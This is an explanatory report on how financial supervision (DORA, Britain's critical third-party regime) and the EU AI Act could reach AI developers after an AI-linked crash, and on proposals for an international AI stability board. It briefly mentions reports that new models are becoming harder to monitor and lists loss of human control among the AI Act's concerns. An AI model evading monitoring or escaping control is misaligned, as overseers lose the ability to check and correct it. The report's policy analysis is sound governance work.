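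Whether job losses lead to a trade war may depend more on governments' finances than on their treaties. In 2008 and 2020 most large economies could cut interest rates and borrow heavily to support workers, and neither crisis led to a trade war like that of the 1930s. With inflation near 4% in the United States and high government debt in many countries, cutting rates and borrowing would be harder after an AI labor shock. Tariffs would then be more attractive because, unlike benefits and wage subsidies, they raise money.

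## Whether rules written after a crash would reach AI developers

Financial regulators can order a bank to stop using an AI model, but most have no power over the company that built it. After a crash, the quickest way for them to regulate that company would be as a supplier to banks. The EU and Britain already have laws that allow this, although by December 2026 neither had applied them to a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Those laws concern the services that financial firms buy, so rules on how developers train and release models would have to come from elsewhere.

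### From the bank to its supplier

If a bank uses an outside company's language model to flag suspicious payments, the bank's supervisor can make the bank test the model, keep a person in charge or switch the model off. The bank is responsible for any mistakes. Skadden notes that such banks often know little about the model's design and training data, or about what the supplier does with the bank's own data.

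A bank can demand some of that information in its contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain contract terms when a financial firm buys technology for an important function. The supplier must let the firm and its supervisor inspect and audit the service, and must help when something goes wrong. The firm must also be able to end the contract without disrupting its business. A developer that wants European banks as customers therefore accepts some regulation through its contracts before any regulator deals with it directly.

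A bank may get an AI model inside another company's software and have no agreement with the developer. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that a few shared suppliers can expose financial firms to the same risks even when the firms use AI for different tasks. To see how many firms depend on one developer, an authority has to collect information from all the firms.

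### The EU's list of critical suppliers

Under DORA, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which technology suppliers to financial firms are critical. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for essential work, and how easily they could switch. Each critical supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer.

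The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data center operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), some companies left off the list arguably met the criteria. On the day the authorities published the list, ChatGPT went offline for many users because of a fault at Cloudflare, an unlisted company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

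At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for joint oversight in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there was no timetable. One possible reason for their interest is that DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, which might reassure cautious customers.

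A lead overseer can demand information from a supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

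The fines do not apply to a supplier that cooperates but rejects the overseer's recommendations. It must explain its refusal, and national supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. That would worry a developer with many banking customers. But supervisors would hesitate to cut off a truly critical supplier, because banks would suddenly lose a service they could not easily replace.

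Many of the suppliers are American, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited. Under DORA, a foreign critical supplier must set up an EU subsidiary within a year to keep serving the EU's financial firms. But the overseer could inspect an office in San Francisco only if the company consented and the American authorities did not object.

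### Britain's critical third parties

In Britain, the Treasury chooses which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI companies as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but none of the four is a specialist AI developer.

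The regulators can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience and make rules for it. If a supplier breaks those rules, they can criticize it publicly and, in a serious case, prohibit it from serving financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

Britain built this system slowly. HM Treasury (2024) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and called for direct oversight only in 2021. Parliament passed the law in 2023, the rules followed in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later. A country that started from nothing after a crash might need just as long. But adding a company to Britain's existing list takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. Britain could therefore start supervising a failed AI supplier within a year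 of a crash, without a new law or another country's agreement.

American bank regulators have had a similar power since 1962, when the Bank Service Company Act let them examine work that outside companies do for banks. In January 2026, EU and British authorities signed a memorandum on cooperating over critical suppliers. If more countries signed such agreements, developers could face fairly consistent supervision in all the main financial centers without a treaty.

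### What these laws leave out

British oversight covers "only the systemic services provided to the financial sector", according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. DORA has much the same focus. An overseer can ask whether a model will stay online, how quickly the developer could restore it after an attack, and whether banks will get a warning before an update changes its answers. The overseer has no authority over what data the developer trains the model on, what dangerous abilities the model acquires, or whether the developer releases it to the public.

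Financial overseers have only narrow authority over AI developers such as Google. Google's cloud subsidiary is on both lists, and Google also trains the Gemini models. The overseers can examine how Google Cloud delivers Gemini to a bank, but they cannot order Google to delay the next version for being too good at hacking.

The selection criteria also miss some dangerous companies, because overseers look for suppliers that financial firms depend on. If criminals used a downloaded model to attack the payment system, the model's developer might have no bank customers, in which case no financial regulator could designate it.

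### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does apply to developers directly. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The company in the earlier example could owe nearly €1.1 billion, about six times the most it could owe under DORA.

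The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm to society, whereas in banking it means that one firm's failure could bring down others. The Act's code of practice singles out four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

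A developer that followed the code would therefore have to consider whether criminals could use its model against banks. It would have less reason to look into herding, which tests of a single model would probably not reveal.

The code also makes developers organize themselves somewhat like banks. They must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Banks have long separated the staff who take risks from those who monitor them, and kept auditors separate from both.

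Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. Three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims (summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026).

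| | DORA | UK critical third parties | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered in December 2026 | 19 suppliers, none of them a specialist AI developer | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Main concern | Reliable and secure services for financial firms | Reliable and secure services for financial firms | Serious harm from the models themselves |
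| Strongest sanction | Daily fines for obstruction, and orders to financial firms to stop using a service | A ban on serving financial firms | Fines of up to 3% of annual revenue, and removal from the EU market |
| Power over a model's release | None | None | Yes, within the EU |

The AI Act covers 27 countries, but it is still a domestic fix. A developer can avoid most of its duties by keeping a model out of the EU, and the EU can change or repeal the law without the consent of any country outside it.

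### Proposals for a stability board

Several proposals would create international AI institutions modeled on financial ones. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board based on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). National regulators and standard-setting bodies would support the board, which would pool expertise, look for dangers and coordinate the response to an AI crisis. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. The essay also proposed a scientific body to assess AI, and talks between the United States and China to prevent an arms race.

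Canada has taken up a similar idea. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, said in September 2026 that a "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 and G20 counterparts and said the body would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

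Carney and Solomon seem to have different bodies in mind. The FSB does not test banks' products or approve them for sale. A board that evaluated every frontier model before release would be more like a medicines regulator, and would need laboratories, access to secret models, and a way to make companies wait. If the board only coordinated national regulators, governments could set it up within months, but it would have no more power over developers than its members already had.

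Solomon said on 3 December that something needed to be set up "very quickly" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). But the Canadian account of Carney's November talks with President Xi mentioned closer cooperation without giving a mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

### Common standards and extra duties

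Governments could also copy the Basel Committee. National AI regulators would agree on minimum tests and security measures, each country would write them into law, and the regulators would review one another's work. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), partly inspired by the Financial Action Task Force's work against money laundering. An international organization would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Its members could then refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries the chips they needed. This could put pressure on a small country that wanted to attract careless developers, but it would hardly work against the United States, which designs most of the chips.

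A third approach would put extra duties on the most important developers, as regulators do with the largest banks. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, instead of to each model above a certain size. Regulators could then examine a company as a whole, including its security, internal controls and unreleased models. Small companies would be exempt, although in time they may be able to do what a large company could do a year earlier.

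American regulators could not add AI developers to the list of financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a company other than a bank qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. Congress would have to change the law, even if everyone agreed that an AI company had caused the crash.

### Capital can be counted, but AI risk cannot

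Basel III relies on a number that supervisors can check, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The AI Act's threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which roughly indicates how powerful the model is but not how safe it is.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model makes a disastrous decision once in 10,000 cases. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If traders used the model for a million decisions a day, they could expect about 100 disastrous ones daily. Even these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

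Capital also protects a bank against dangers nobody foresaw. A bank with enough equity survives a large loss whether the cause is a housing slump, a fraud or a pandemic, but testing an AI system protects only against the failures testers look for. Governments could require AI developers to hold money in reserve, which would help compensate victims but would not stop an attack or a bank run.

International bank standards also grew out of national supervision. When central banks set up the Basel Committee, its members already employed bank inspectors and had the legal power to close banks. Most countries have no comparable regulator for AI developers, so an international committee would have few experienced officials to draw on.

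### How defenders of the analogy could reply

The first Basel accord was crude too, and supervisors spent decades improving it. An imperfect AI standard could still be worth having if regulators could revise it quickly. Some requirements don't depend on measuring how dangerous a system is. For example, an inspector can check whether a developer protects its models from theft, reports accidents and can shut a system down.

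Government institutes that evaluate AI could also become the missing supervisors. Wilkinson and colleagues want these institutes to have formal authority in a crisis and enough funding to use it, with the conditions that trigger their powers agreed in advance. They also recommend investing in ways to shut down models and distribute software fixes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute already tests how well models can hack. Governments could start with cyberattacks, where tests are most advanced, and address herding later.

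This is a good answer for cyberattacks, but the institutes are still far from being supervisors. The British one has no legal power to stop a release and depends on developers for early access. Ten members, including the United States and the EU but not China, formed an international network of such institutes in 2024. Test results also go out of date with every new model. One of the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic was about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

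### A first step towards wider rules, or a substitute for them

Financial rules have spread well beyond banks before. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed a binding resolution, supported by both the United States and China, that ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money. A treaty against financing terrorism, which only four states had ratified before the attacks, took effect in April 2002. The Financial Action Task Force took on terrorist financing in October 2001 and extended its standards to casinos, estate agents and lawyers in 2003.

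Supervision of AI suppliers could spread in a similar way. Inspectors would learn how developers work, developers would get used to inspections, and incident reports collected in a common format would give governments facts to negotiate over. Financial officials might also join those calling for wider rules. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's governor asked governments in September to test frontier models more before release. He would have a stronger case if a released model had just helped to shut down a bank.

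The rules of 2001 are a limited precedent, because they made casinos and lawyers watch for dirty money but did not otherwise change how those businesses operated. The terrorists also had no major power to defend them, while the United States might defend the largest AI developers, which are among its most valuable companies.

Financial rules could also take the place of wider ones. After a crash, ministers would want to announce something within weeks. If they put OpenAI and Anthropic under financial supervision, many voters might think the government had dealt with the problem. Developers would have good reason to accept this, because a duty to provide reliable service to banks would cost them much less than a limit on training. Attention would then move on, as Wilkinson and colleagues warn it does after any crisis.

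Whether new rules reached AI developers would depend largely on what caused the crash. If an AI supplier went offline for a week, governments would be right to stop at designating suppliers for supervision and requiring backup systems, and few people would see a reason to regulate training. If attackers used a newly released model to break into banks, supervising the banks' suppliers would not be enough, and the debate would center on the developer's decision to release the model.

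Some governments want wider rules without waiting for a crash. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight at the UN in September 2026, while the United States rejected regulation. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterms, hoping that a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain could use the position to seek worldwide safeguards against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.
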